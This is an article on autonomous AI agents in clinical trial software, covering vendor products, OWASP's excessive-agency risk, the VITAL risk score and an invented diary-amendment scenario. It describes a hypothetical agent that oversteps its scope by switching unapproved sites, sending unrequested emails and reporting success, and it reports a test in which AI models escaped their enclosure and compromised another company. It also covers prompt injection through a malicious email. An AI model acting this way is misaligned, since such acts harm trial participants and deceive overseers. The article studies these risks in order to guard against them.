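# Autonomous AI Agents in Clinical Trial Management Systems: The Risks of Excess Autonomy and the Guardrails Against Them

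## Trial management systems and the agents that work in them

A clinical trial tests a drug or other treatment on people under a written plan called the protocol. Modern trials run on connected software systems that schedule the work, collect the measurements and keep the documents. Since 2025, several companies have begun selling AI agents for these systems. An agent here is a language-model system that pursues a goal by planning steps and calling other software, choosing each next step based on the results so far. If a company gives the agent write access, the technical ability to create, change or delete records and settings, the agent can alter a trial while patients are taking part in it. Much of the debate about these products is about how much an agent should do without asking anyone and which guardrails it needs. A guardrail is any measure that limits what the agent can do or the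 harm that follows.

### The software and the people who use it

The sponsor, usually a drug company, starts the trial and is responsible for it. Sponsors often hire a contract research organisation (CRO) to run the trial day to day. Patients rarely deal with either. They go to a site, which is a hospital or clinic where a principal investigator, usually a doctor, is responsible for them during the trial. Monitors, also called clinical research associates (CRAs), check the sites' work on the sponsor's behalf, for instance by comparing the data a site has entered with the patient's medical notes.

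Between them these people use five main kinds of software:

- The clinical trial management system (CTMS) is the planner. It tracks which sites are open, when monitors visit them, and which milestones and payments are due. People also use "trial management system" loosely for the whole connected set, and the loose sense suits agents better, since one agent may have connections to several of the products.
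- Electronic data capture (EDC) holds the forms into which site staff enter what they measure at each visit. Its edit checks are small rules that flag a missing or implausible value. A flagged value usually leads to a query, which is a written question to the site.
- The electronic trial master file (eTMF) is the archive: every version of the protocol and the consent form, the ethics approvals, the training records, the monitors' reports. An inspector uses it to reconstruct what happened and who allowed it.
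- Randomisation and trial supply management (RTSM) assigns each participant to a treatment by chance and gives the site the number of the drug kit to hand over. In a blinded trial it also conceals which treatment the kit contains.
- Electronic clinical outcome assessment (eCOA) puts questionnaires and diaries on a phone or tablet. When patients answer about themselves, the trade calls it ePRO, for electronic patient-reported outcome.

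These systems exchange data, so a change in one usually affects others. Suppose a data manager moves a clinic visit from week 4 to week 6 in the EDC. The RTSM may have to supply each patient with six weeks of tablets, the diary app needs a new date for its visit questionnaire, and the site's payment falls due later in the CTMS. The eTMF has to hold the approved protocol version that justifies these changes. Integration software passes such changes along in some trials, but in others staff retype them, and any system they forget to update keeps the old schedule. *AI Agents in Clinical Development*, a chapter of an online book on trial technology, treats EDC, CTMS, eTMF and RTSM as the core layer, with integration software between them and analytics on top that turn trial events into risk signals.

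The average protocol for a phase 3 trial (a large, late trial before approval) involved about 5.96 million data points in 2025, up from 3.56 million in 2020. These figures come from research by the industry group TransCelerate BioPharma and the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, cited in *As the dream of the autonomous clinical trial dawns* (Buntz, 2026).

Regulators decide whether a drug may go on sale from trial records, without examining the participants, so a wrong record can mislead them about the drug even if every patient received perfect care. Pamela Tenaerts, chief medical officer of the trial software company Medable, gave Buntz an example of a possible safety problem that someone would notice only by checking two systems. The EDC shows that a patient has started a new medicine, but the safety system has no adverse event from the same time. The patient may have had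 a harmless reason to start the medicine, or the site may have forgotten to report a side effect.

The settings in a trial system matter as much as the data entered in it. If a trial uses a symptom diary to evaluate a drug, the schedule of phone prompts to patients is part of how the trial measures symptoms, so changing the schedule changes the measurement. For this reason, trial systems keep an audit trail, which is a secure, time-stamped log of who or what changed each record, with the old and new values.

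### How an agent works through a task

A person might ask an agent to list the sites that do not yet have ethics approval for the newest protocol. The software around the language model passes this goal to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools, such as one that reads site records in the CTMS and one that searches the eTMF. The model drafts a plan and then produces a tool call, which is a short structured request that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result, perhaps a table of 40 sites with their approval dates.

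The result goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. Five sites have no date, so the model requests a search of the eTMF for their approval letters. For one site, the search returns two letters, one of which refers to an older protocol. The model requests the text of both, compares the version numbers, and continues until it has an answer for every site or reaches its step limit. *AI Agents in Clinical Development* gives this kind of task as an example of what agents could do in trial operations. Its example is checking whether a site has an updated approval from its institutional review board (the American name for an ethics committee), which the chapter classes as a problem of finding and verifying records rather than writing.

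A fixed script could do part of the job. It would run the same searches in the same order every time, so its author could list everything it might do and test each branch. But it would fail on a letter filed under an unexpected name. An agent can often recover by trying a different search or opening a document to see what it is. This flexibility means that nobody can list the agent's actions beforehand.

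A chatbot that only answers questions may state that a site has approval when it has none, but the mistake affects the trial only if a person acts on the answer. An agent with write access to the CTMS could enter the false approval itself, and other software could then act on that entry before anyone reads it.

In both cases, the language model produces only text. The surrounding software controls whether a request is executed, and engineers can add a check at that point. Common connection standards make it easier to do this consistently. The Model Context Protocol, introduced by the AI company Anthropic, defines how an AI application connects to outside data and functions. *AI Agents in Clinical Development* says the protocol is valuable for regulated work because it makes it possible to enforce access controls and log every tool call. It also makes it quick to connect an agent to another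 system. How much of the loop should run before a person reviews it is a matter of degree, with recognised levels between a drafting aid and an unsupervised system.

### What agents do in trials in late 2026

Agents in trial management systems mostly read, sort and draft. Venu Mallarapu, chief transformation and AI officer at eClinical Solutions, told Buntz that an average customer has three to five defined AI uses in data review and reporting, and that in most of them the AI drafts or triages material while a person takes the action. He knew of no customer whose agents both process trial data and make decisions without human involvement. Tenaerts said of her own company's product, "Most of what the agent does isn't autonomous." Both executives sell agents to a cautious industry and have a reason to stress human control, but the more detailed product descriptions are largely consistent with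 their accounts.

In one eClinical product, agents read raw trial data and a specification, write programs that convert the data into a standard format for analysis, and run those programs. The user then sees a confidence rating for each conversion and decides how closely to review it.

Medable has had agents on sale for the longest of the three companies that the trade press most often sets side by side. Medable (2025) announced in September 2025 that its Agent Studio, for building agents, and its CRA Agent were available. The CRA Agent gathers and summarises data from several systems for monitors and automates routine monitoring and communication, with human oversight in what the company calls critical areas. Two more products followed quickly:

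- The TMF Agent collects documents from shared inboxes and drives, classifies them and extracts details such as dates. Medable has it prepare each document for a person to review before a one-click submission to the eTMF, which may be another company's product.
- An agent for principal investigators, which Medable launched in January 2026, helps them oversee the eCOA data from their own site.

In June 2026 Medable added an agent whose purpose is closer to controlling a whole trial. Buntz (2026) reports in *Medable’s Digital Data Flow Agent focuses on protocol translation* that it converts a protocol from a document into structured data in a standard format, so that an amendment can pass into connected documents and systems without anyone retyping it. That would remove a source of error, but retyping, though slow and dull, also gives a person in each system a chance to notice that something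 is wrong. Buntz recalls that in January 2024, when Medable first used AI to turn a protocol into a working diary app, its chief executive Michelle Longmire confined the technology to rote tasks in low-risk areas. By 2026 a Medable executive told him that the company saw room in the longer term for "much more self-driving agents".

Veeva, whose products include an eTMF, a CTMS and an EDC, has announced more ambitious plans but delivered less. On 27 May, Veeva (2026) announced Falcon, a platform of agents for drug development. Its first tasks will include filing and checking the quality of trial master file documents, and Veeva plans to make it available to early adopters in November. On its product page, Veeva describes agents that carry out multi-step processes from end to end, "escalating to people only for exceptions". With Medable's TMF Agent, by contrast, a person reviews documents before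 they go into the file.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that any customer was using Falcon Clinical Intake, Veeva's Falcon product for trials. In its quarterly results of 3 December, Veeva (2026) reported live customers for Falcon MLR, which checks promotional material and is not used to run trials. For Clinical Intake, it claimed only "strong early adopter interest". Chief executive Peter Gassner told investors the same day that the clinical product was not far behind, and said of the steps needed to establish the Falcon business, "I think it is going to happen, but I have no proof". These remarks come from MarketBeat's *Veeva Systems Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, a software-generated summary, so they deserve some caution. The results alone are enough to classify Clinical Intake as an announced product. Veeva's separate Vault AI agents, which help people work inside its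 applications, are already in use.

Veeva (2026) also announced a Study Builder Agent on 24 September, with early adopters planned for December. The agent runs as a plug-in for Claude Cowork, an agent application from Anthropic. It configures the EDC's forms, visits and edit checks from a protocol, then generates test data and automates the testing. This work matters more for the integrity of a trial than document filing does, because an error in an edit check affects every value the check should have caught, rather than a single record.

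It is harder to tell how much autonomy Medidata's Dot has. Dot runs inside the company's existing trial platform and, according to Buntz, supports protocol feasibility, data management and risk monitoring. Medidata calls it a companion, agent and "trial orchestrator" that helps teams simulate outcomes, automate workflows and choose their next action. It is part of Medidata Plus, a subscription launched in July 2026 that also automates the design of EDC forms and eCOA questionnaires. Recommending an action leaves the decision with a person, but "automate workflows" could range from sending a reminder to changing a live study, and a buyer would have to ask which.

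There is little independent evidence about agents in trial management systems. Buntz reports a survey, paid for by Medidata, in which the research firm Everest Group asked 200 senior people at drug, biotech and contract research companies about AI in general. A third of the organisations used it in at least a handful of trials. Among those using it in trial operations, 82% had 18 months of experience or less, and 63% said they required human oversight.

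*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) provides a better check on the vendors' claims. The review draws on 94 sources and scores each use of AI in trial operations from 0 to 8, according to the type of study behind it, how realistic the data were, whether anyone had tested the tool in a real workflow, and whether the studies reported on oversight. No use scored above 6, and high maturity starts at 7. Even the best-supported use, matching patients to trials, rested mainly on past data or simulated screening. The researchers devised the scale themselves, have not validated it, and chose sources by relevance instead of appraising every eligible study, so the exact scores are weak evidence. But their result held when they weighted the criteria differently. The review covers AI of every kind, and agents that reconfigure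 a trial are newer than most of the tools in it.

### Kalvaci's agent, and her case for limits

In pharmaphorum's *Agentic AI and the human element*, Ece Kalvaci, a software engineer at the trial company Lindus Health, describes an agent that does more than file or summarise. She writes that it may navigate a trial management system on its own, identify the relevant settings and data points, and create the objects and processes the trial needs. Such objects would be things like visits, forms and reminders. The agent then checks its output against the original requirements while the person who set the task does something else. Kalvaci works on machine-learning tools for trial design, so she has an interest in the method's success. She names no product and gives no test results, and her wording ("may", "in some implementations") is consistent with only some systems having this capability.

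Her argument for such agents starts with how trials are set up now. Clinical, data and operations teams each build their own part, and often discover only at site training or during enrolment that the parts do not fit. In one of her examples, a protocol requires patients to report daily but the system sends weekly reminders. An agent with access to both the protocol and the reminder schedule could flag the conflict before any patient misses a daily report.

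She also says that automation with too much autonomy can derail a trial, and that agents without guardrails such as audit logs and coded constraints add significant risk. An audit log lets people find out afterwards what the agent did, so they can correct it and explain it to an inspector. A coded constraint is a rule in ordinary software, outside the language model, that allows, blocks or holds an action before it takes effect. Kalvaci adds strict permissions, a clear line between what the agent may touch and what a person must change or review, and final human sign-off.

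She bases this on engineering judgement and reports no incident. Her judgement is sound on one point in her description. An agent that checks its own output will probably catch a form it forgot to create, but it is much less likely to catch a requirement it misread, because it may well misread it the same way again. A check by a separate rule or person does not repeat that mistake.

### The example amendment

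An invented trial, similar to Kalvaci's diary example, is useful for trying out each guardrail. It has 40 sites and 400 participants, who record their symptoms once a week on a phone. Partway through, the sponsor decides that weekly entries miss short flare-ups and amends the protocol to require daily entries. Twenty-eight sites, with 280 participants, have approval for the change, but the other 12, with 120 participants, do not have it yet. Nobody is at fault, because ethics committees meet on different dates and some countries take longer than others.

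A site ordinarily may not follow an amended protocol until the responsible ethics committee has approved the amendment and, where the law requires it, the national regulator has cleared it. Sponsors may act sooner to remove an immediate hazard to participants, but introducing a more detailed diary does not fall under that exception. After approval, the site's staff still need training on the new version, and if the committee has asked for a revised consent form, each participant has to sign it before the daily prompts begin.

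A competent team would carry out the change roughly as follows.

1. The sponsor's clinicians and statisticians finish the amendment together. The statisticians also settle how the analysis will combine weekly and daily entries, because the trial will contain both.
2. The sponsor or CRO submits the amendment for approval. As each approval letter arrives, staff file it in the eTMF and enter its date against the right site in the CTMS.
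3. Data managers build the daily diary as a new version in a test copy of the eCOA system, and leave the weekly version as it is. They adjust the EDC's edit checks to match, so that a participant on the daily diary has seven expected entries a week and a participant on the weekly diary has one.
4. Somebody who did not build the new version tests it with dummy participants, including the reminders, the time zones and the handling of missed days. A named person then approves its release.
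5. For each approved site, the study manager compares the letter in the eTMF with the date in the CTMS, confirms the training and any new consent forms, and only then switches on the daily diary for that site. The RTSM stays untouched, since nobody's treatment has changed.
6. Monitors look at the first week of entries. The 12 remaining sites continue with the weekly diary, and the team repeats the fifth step for each of them when its approval comes.

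The team can check the diary schedule by calculating how many entries to expect. Before the amendment, the team expected 400 a week. With 280 participants reporting daily and 120 weekly, it should now expect 2,080. If the system's schedule shows 2,800, somebody has switched on the daily diary everywhere.

The case also complicates Kalvaci's example of the useful agent. The approval letters and CTMS dates show that the weekly diary setting is right at 12 sites, even though the newest protocol calls for daily reports. A tool that compares that protocol with the live settings would flag those sites as mismatches. An agent with write access and the goal of making the diary match the protocol might then change them to daily, and it could not detect the error if it had read only the protocol and the diary settings.

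## What counts as too much autonomy, and how the risk is scored

An agent has excess autonomy when it can do more without approval than its task needs, or more than the available checks can cover. If an agent switches all 40 sites to the daily diary when only 28 are approved, its sponsor gave it too much autonomy. An agent assigned to switch only the 28 approved sites needs write access, but it still has too much autonomy if no rule or person compares each site with its approval letter before the switch.

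### Three ways to give an agent too much

Security engineers use a wider term, excessive agency. It comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets a system take damaging actions when its language model produces unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output. The model may have made something up, or an attacker may have planted instructions in a document that the agent reads, a trick called prompt injection. OWASP names three root causes, and one agent can have all of them:

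- Excessive functionality means that the agent's tools can do things its task does not require. Suppose a study manager wants an agent to list the sites without approval, which takes only reading. The IT team installs a connector to the diary system that can also publish new diary schedules.
- Excessive permissions means that the agent's account reaches too far. An agent should prepare changes for the 28 approved sites, but it logs in as an administrator who can change all 40, along with every other trial the sponsor runs.
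- Excessive autonomy means that the agent takes a high-impact action that nobody and nothing outside it has checked. The agent has a suitable tool and an account for the right trial, and it turns on daily prompts for participants without waiting for the study manager.

OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a person's email. Its mail tool can also send messages, and a malicious email tricks the model into forwarding private information to an attacker. A read-only mail tool, a read-only login or a rule that the user must press "send" would each prevent this. In a trial, the choice of fix depends on the agent's job. An agent that reports on sites can work with a read-only tool, but one that has to change the diary needs write access, so its safety relies on narrower permissions and on approval.

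The first two causes, excessive functionality and excessive permissions, are old problems that engineers have long experience in reducing. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists "excessive agency" as another term for running a program with unnecessary privileges, and mentions only these two causes. The right amount of autonomy is harder to set because it depends on what an action does once it takes effect.

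OWASP moved excessive agency from sixth place to third in the August 2026 edition of its list of AI application risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. For the first time, the project compared its experts' ranking with a large body of recorded incidents. In the press release from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that the expert ranking and the incident data match most clearly on this risk. Zenity has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The list also covers AI applications in general, so the ranking does not show how often excessive agency harms clinical trials.

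For agents, OWASP recommends "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Applying this principle requires a way to judge how much autonomy an agent already has.

### What the agent could do if a control failed

In *VITAL*, a preprint on validating agents in drug development, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) argue that a risk rating should start from an agent's effective autonomy rather than its nominal autonomy. Nominal autonomy means the actions the agent's workflow permits. A sponsor might describe it by saying that its diary agent "only drafts changes". Effective autonomy covers every action the agent could plausibly take through its tools, credentials and connections if a control failed or an attacker got in.

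Suppose the diary agent is instructed to prepare drafts and stop, but its account can also publish them. Its nominal autonomy is limited to drafting, but its effective autonomy includes publishing to the live diaries of 400 participants, because it could do so after misreading a single instruction. Firmer instructions would not change its effective autonomy, but removing the account's right to publish would reduce it.

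Burugupalli and colleagues support their argument with a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models, during an internal test of their hacking ability, escaped the test enclosure through an unknown flaw in a proxy server and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. They conclude that companies should treat both test enclosures and instructions to the model as controls that can fail. Their definition counts only "foreseeable" failures, but raters could disagree about which failures are foreseeable. A strict rater could assume that any control may fail and give almost every agent with a powerful account a high rating, while a lenient one could trust the vendor's settings.

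### How VITAL turns autonomy into a number

VITAL was written by people at AstraZeneca, the contract research organisation IQVIA, the chip maker NVIDIA and the University of California, Irvine. AstraZeneca supported the project, and two of the four worked examples are its own systems, so companies that build and use agents helped design the scale for rating them. VITAL draws on 113 published sources, a comparison of existing regulations and standards, and interviews with 18 experts. Only five of the published sources dealt with autonomy limits and approval gates, the topics that matter most here.

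A rater begins with the agent's base risk, A, on a ladder of ten steps.

| Step | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Retrieves information | Finds a passage in the protocol |
| A2 | Summarises it | Extracts the visit schedule |
| A3 | Points out patterns without ranking them | Notes that visits are frequent and their time windows tight |
| A4 | Applies fixed rules | Scores a feasibility risk against set thresholds |
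| A5 | Recommends, and a person decides | Ranks possible endpoints |
| A6 | Recommends using several contextual signals | Ranks sites by location, staffing and competing trials |
| A7 | Carries out pre-approved actions within a set scope | Sends follow-up messages to sites |
| A8 | Plans how to reach a goal and carries out the steps | Works through open monitoring findings until they are closed |
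| A9 | Balances competing goals | Divides monitoring effort by cost, speed and risk |
| A10 | Changes its own decision rules over time | Updates its own feasibility scoring |

If an agent falls between two steps, a rater may give it a half-point score, such as 5.5. Three multipliers then adjust the base risk for the setting in which the agent works.

| Multiplier | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
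| Reversibility | Easy to reverse | Partly reversible | Difficult to reverse | Not used |
| Transparency | Transparent | Partly explainable | Hard to explain or contest | Not used |
| Patient impact | None plausible | Indirect | Affects eligibility | Direct care or a safety-critical action |

The formula is:

R = A × M(reversibility) × M(transparency) × M(patient)

R ranges from 1 to 67.5. A score below 5 is Low, from 5 up to 10 Moderate, from 10 up to 20 High, from 20 up to 35 Very High, and above 35 Critical. The category determines how much testing, documentation and monitoring the agent needs. The rater first scores the agent without counting controls such as human review, then separately assesses the risk that remains with those controls in place.

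Multiplication alone can give a patient-facing agent a low score. An agent that summarises urgent safety reports for a doctor might be A2, transparent and easy to correct, with a patient multiplier of 3. It scores 6, which is only Moderate, although an omission from the summary could hurt someone. Burugupalli and colleagues therefore add a patient floor rule. A patient multiplier of 1.5 makes the category at least High, and a multiplier of 3 makes it at least Very High, so the safety summariser moves from Moderate to Very High. If the multiplier is 3 and the agent is at A7 or above, the category is Critical regardless of the calculated score.

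### Scoring the example amendment

The first example is an agent with live write access whose goal is to make the diary match the new protocol. It decides which settings to change and changes them itself, so it is at A8. Reversibility scores 1.5 because someone can restore the old schedule, but participants will already have answered the extra prompts, and no one can recover the measurements that the weekly schedule would have produced. The log lists each tool call but may not include the agent's reason for treating an unapproved site as a mismatch, so transparency scores 1.25. Patient impact also scores 1.25 because it is indirect: the diary does not affect anyone's treatment or eligibility.

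8 × 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 18.75, or High.

Now suppose the sponsor redesigns the agent. The study team approves a list of sites and a single change, from the weekly to the daily version, and the agent drafts that change for each listed site. Each draft shows the approval letter it is based on, and anyone on the team can discard it before it affects a participant. The agent is now at A7 and scores 1.0 for both reversibility and transparency.

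7 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 8.75, or Moderate.

The redesign roughly halves the score, but several of the judgements behind these two numbers are open to dispute.

| Judgement changed | Live write access | Drafts only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.75, High | 8.75, Moderate |
| Both versions are partly reversible (1.25) | 15.6, High | 10.9, High |
| Transparency is one step worse in each version | 22.5, Very High | 10.9, High |
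| The drafting agent still plans its own work (A8) | 18.75, High | 10.0, High |
| Diary scores affect eligibility for a later stage (1.5) | 22.5, Very High | 10.5, High |
| Site staff rely on the diary to spot dangerous symptoms (3.0) | 45, Critical | 21, raised to Critical by the floor rule |

An A8 agent with indirect patient impact scores at least 10, so with live write access it is rated High even if the rater makes every other judgement in its favour. A single less favourable judgement in any row, however, would remove the Moderate rating.

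To move the agent from A8 to A7, the sponsor also has to make live settings unreachable from the agent's account. If that account can still publish, the agent's effective autonomy has barely changed. An approval step in the workflow doesn't justify the lower number, because it is a control that the rater should leave out of the base risk.

Patient impact is the weakest multiplier for this case. The extra prompts would put 120 people on a version of the protocol that their ethics committees have not approved, perhaps without the consent the committees would require. No step on the patient scale describes that, and the nearest is "indirect", which scores 1.25. Burugupalli and colleagues give the same score to a system that analyses how common a disease is before anyone has designed a trial.

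### What the number does and does not measure

That epidemiology system has read-only access to its data. A planning component breaks a research question into steps, and other components choose the patient group, run the statistics and write the report. People approve the question, the definition of the group, the analysis plan and the final report. The planning puts the system at A8, so it scores 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, which is High. The redesigned diary agent scores lower, even though it writes drafts inside a running trial, because the ladder ranks open-ended planning above the execution of pre-approved actions, regardless of what an agent can write to.

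This order makes some sense if the score is meant to set the amount of testing, since a tester can list every pre-approved change but not every action a planner might take. The order is hard to defend as a measure of harm, because a flawed epidemiology report has to pass several reviewers before it affects a trial.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, avoid the problem by using two scales. One measures autonomy by the role left to people, from a person who commands every step to one who only watches. The other measures agency, which here means what the system can perceive and affect:

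1. It works only on text that a person supplies.
2. It uses safe local tools.
3. It reads external systems.
4. It writes drafts and other records that are cheap to undo.
5. It makes changes that are costly to undo, such as final submissions.

On this second scale, the epidemiology system scores 3, the drafting agent 4 and the agent with live write access 5. These scores match the damage each could do much better than those on the first scale. Safin and Balta consider a read-only system workable at high autonomy, even under strict compliance rules, because it cannot alter official records. They also treat reversibility as a property of the action. A manager's signature determines who is responsible for switching on the diary, but it does not make the switch easier to undo. Their evidence is thin, since they illustrate the scales with two public-sector examples and have not tested them empirically.

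A separate objection to VITAL is that it does arithmetic on ranks. The numbers on its ladder give the order of the levels but not the distances between them. The formula treats A8 as twice as risky as A4, though nobody has shown that it is. The half-steps also assume that the levels are evenly spaced.

Burugupalli and colleagues scored their four examples again with different multiplier values, which changed some of the risk ratings. With the original values, a system that recommends ways to rescue slow enrolment scored 11.7 and the epidemiology system scored 10.0, both High. With a smaller spread between the values, they scored 8.0 and 8.8, so both fell to Moderate and their order reversed. The safest and riskiest examples kept their places in the ranking.

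They reply to such objections that the values are illustrative. They chose the numbers to spread the examples across the categories and did not derive them from data. They expect each organisation to calibrate the multipliers and thresholds to its own work. They also concede that the factors may interact. The formula raises the score for poor transparency by the same percentage whether or not an action can be undone, although an unexplained change probably matters more when it is permanent. They call the formula an operational decision aid.

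That is a fair defence of a tool for sorting one company's agents, though calibration cannot fix every problem. Recalculating the example amendment with the two alternative sets of values gives 22.6 (Very High) and 12.1 (High) for live write access, and 9.5 and 7.7 (both Moderate) for drafting, so the gap between the two designs remains. The odd result for the epidemiology system also remains. It has the same multipliers as the drafting agent, so its score is eight-sevenths as large whatever values a company picks, and only a different ladder would change that.

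A sponsor could also use calibration to lower an inconvenient rating, choosing a smaller spread to move an agent from High to Moderate and so doing less validation. It would be safer to set the values before scoring any agent and to record the reasons. Good data for choosing them will be scarce for some time. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 223 studies and found that most research still uses benchmarks and controlled evaluations.

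Burugupalli and colleagues plan to try VITAL on three to five systems at AstraZeneca and IQVIA over 12 to 18 months. One proposed measure is whether independent raters assign the same agent to the same category. Until results are available, a sponsor could ask two people to score an agent separately and use the higher category if they disagree.

### A simpler scale

Some schemes do without arithmetic. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, sort medical language models into four levels:

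- L0 explains general information, such as what an MRI scan is.
- L1 extracts and combines information, for instance by pulling a medication list from a discharge note.
- L2 recommends something for a particular patient but takes no action.
- L3 plans and uses tools, then queues its actions for a person to review.

The redesigned diary agent belongs at L3. The agent with live write access falls outside the scale, because even the highest level requires explicit review before an action. A study manager could see that quickly, without deciding whether a change is "partly" or "difficult" to reverse. Two raters would probably agree more often on these levels than on a VITAL score, although that is a guess about both schemes.

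The drawback is that the top level is very broad. An agent that queues a reminder email and one that queues a dose change are both at L3, but a sponsor would be foolish to test them equally. Ye and colleagues designed the levels to help choose how to evaluate medical models in clinical care, so they had no reason to separate a trial's diary settings from its payment records. A sponsor could use the four levels to screen out agents that act without review and a VITAL-style score to compare the rest.

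### Whether administrative tasks can run without approval

The scales don't settle whether a sponsor should let any agent act without anyone approving its work. Many companies would start with administration. *Setting the Limits of Autonomy with Autonomous Agents for Clinical Research* (2025), an Applied Clinical Trials article by two executives of Medable, which sells such agents, quotes an unnamed AI strategist at one of the ten largest drug companies. The strategist would keep people involved in key safety activities but says that "other admin tasks can be made fully autonomous". The executives suggest near-full independence for an agent that uploads documents, but want qualified people to review reports of serious adverse events, regulatory submissions and protocol amendments. They also acknowledge that an agent could repeat one error across thousands of processes within milliseconds.

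Ngo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, focus on the agent's permissions rather than the type of task. They write that potential harm is generally proportional to the scope of a tool's permissions, and one safeguard they describe holds any action that alters the medical record until a person approves it. Under such a rule, even clerical changes to the record would need approval. Their subject is hospital laboratories, where a wrong record can quickly affect a patient's care, so applying the rule to every entry in a trial's planning software would be stricter than they propose. It would also take a great deal of staff time, and reviewers who approve hundreds of trivial changes tend to stop reading them.

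In one of Safin and Balta's public-sector examples, an agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. At first, staff had to confirm every email. As the sorting became more accurate, the designers dropped that step and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. They class the email as a reversible action because a recipient would notice a misdirected document. That reasoning fails for some trial correspondence, because an email that reveals which treatment a participant is receiving breaks the blinding as soon as the wrong person opens it.

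Whether a task is administrative is therefore a poor test on its own. In the example amendment, the Medable executives' rule would require qualified people to review the amended protocol, but it could still let an agent do the clerical work of filing the 28 approval letters and entering their dates in the CTMS. Suppose the agent mistakes a letter about the older protocol for the new approval and enters its date against one of the 12 waiting sites. If the study manager still compares the letter with the date before switching on the diary, the error takes a few minutes to fix. If the diary instead switches on automatically when the date is entered, the error starts daily prompts at a site that has no approval for them.

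## How an agent's mistake spreads through a trial

In the example amendment, the study manager tells the agent on a Monday morning to "implement the amendment". The agent can change settings in the diary system and the EDC, update the CTMS and email the sites. It reads the new protocol, which requires daily entries, and finds 40 sites using the weekly diary. The manager does not mention ethics approval, and the agent interprets the instruction as covering all 40 sites.

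The agent switches every site to the daily version and sets the EDC's edit checks to seven entries a week for each participant. It marks the amendment as implemented in the CTMS, emails the sites to say that the daily diary is in use, and reports to the study manager that the amendment is live. The agent's account has permission to do all of this, so no system rejects a request. The result is roughly what the sponsor wanted at 28 sites, but at the other 12, 120 participants begin receiving daily prompts that their ethics committees have not approved.

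The mistake breaks a rule that predates agents. ICH, the international council that writes the main standard for running trials, says in its E6(R3) guideline that updates for an amendment should go live at each site only once that site has its approvals. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) also says the trial team should decide whether a change applies to all participants or only to some, a decision the agent skipped.

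### Who could notice, and when

Each connected system now carries on from the wrong setting.

| System | What happens at the 12 sites | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| eCOA | Phones pick up the new schedule and prompt 120 participants every day | Participants, on the first evening, though most will assume the prompt is correct |
| Email | Coordinators receive a notice that the daily diary is in use | A coordinator who knows that approval is pending, within hours or days |
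| EDC | Edit checks flag each missed day and send queries | Site staff, from about the second day |
| CTMS | The sites drop off the list of those still to be switched | The study manager, if she compares the list with the approval dates |
| eTMF | The file has no approval letter to support the change | A monitor within weeks, or an inspector years later |
| RTSM | Nothing, because the treatment has not changed | Nobody |

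The site coordinator has the best chance of catching the mistake early. But because the email comes from the sponsor, a busy coordinator may assume that the approval arrived and somebody forgot to forward it.

Counting diary entries can reveal the mistake only if the expected number comes from a source the agent didn't change. A data manager who calculates that number from the approval letters gets 2,080 a week and will see up to 720 extra entries. A dashboard that takes it from the EDC will show nothing wrong, because the agent changed the EDC as well. The expected number there is now 2,800, which matches the number of entries the phones request.

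Burugupalli and colleagues regard human oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. On that Monday, no one person has all three. The coordinator knows that approval is missing but cannot change the sponsor's settings. The study manager can have them changed, but the report she received describes a success.

### What it means for the participants and the analysis

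The immediate harm to most of the 120 participants is small, amounting to six extra prompts a week. The sponsor still has to decide whether running the unapproved version counts as a serious breach, which EU law requires it to report within seven days. It also has to decide what to do with the extra entries. It cannot quietly delete them, because ICH allows a sponsor to change participants' data only with a justification, the investigator's prior agreement and a written record.

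The statisticians have a harder problem because daily and weekly answers are not interchangeable. For a weekly question, people have to remember seven days, while for a daily one they report only on that day. If someone restores the weekly diary on Thursday, that week will have a few daily entries and perhaps one weekly entry, and the analysis plan doesn't cover either case.

Missing entries can also bias the result. Suppose the diary scores symptoms from 0 to 10. In a typical week, a participant on placebo has five quiet days at 1 and two flare days at 8, for an average of 3. A participant on the drug has six quiet days and one flare day, for an average of 2, so the drug lowers the average by one point. If both participants feel too ill to fill in the diary during a flare, their records contain only quiet days, both average 1, and the drug appears to have no effect.

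A daily diary carries this risk at the 28 approved sites too, but there the sponsor has trained the staff and planned the analysis. At the other 12, participants receive prompts that nobody has explained to them, so they will probably skip more of them. The damage is limited because participants on the drug and on placebo at the same site switch on the same day, so the switch does not by itself favour either group.

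### Where such mistakes start

The agent's misreading was ordinary. A human data manager would probably have heard in a meeting that 12 sites were waiting, but the agent had only its instruction and the records it retrieved. The protocol does not settle the matter, because an amendment describes what should happen in the trial and leaves out much of what the software needs. YPrime's *eCOA Case Study* describes a phase 3 cancer trial in which an amendment added two questionnaires and extra treatment arms, with sites on different regulatory timelines. YPrime reports finding gaps between the written amendment and the diary system's requirements that nobody else had noticed. The company sells eCOA services and gives no figures, but any person or agent configuring a diary has to fill such gaps, and an agent may guess.

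An agent can also do more than anyone requested. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter for managers of academic hospitals, calls this scope creep. In its example, an agent that sorts a clinic's inbox notices a test result and drafts a message to the patient, which was not part of its job. The emails to the 12 sites are another example. The instruction to "implement" did not clearly include notifying anyone, and the emails made the error look official.

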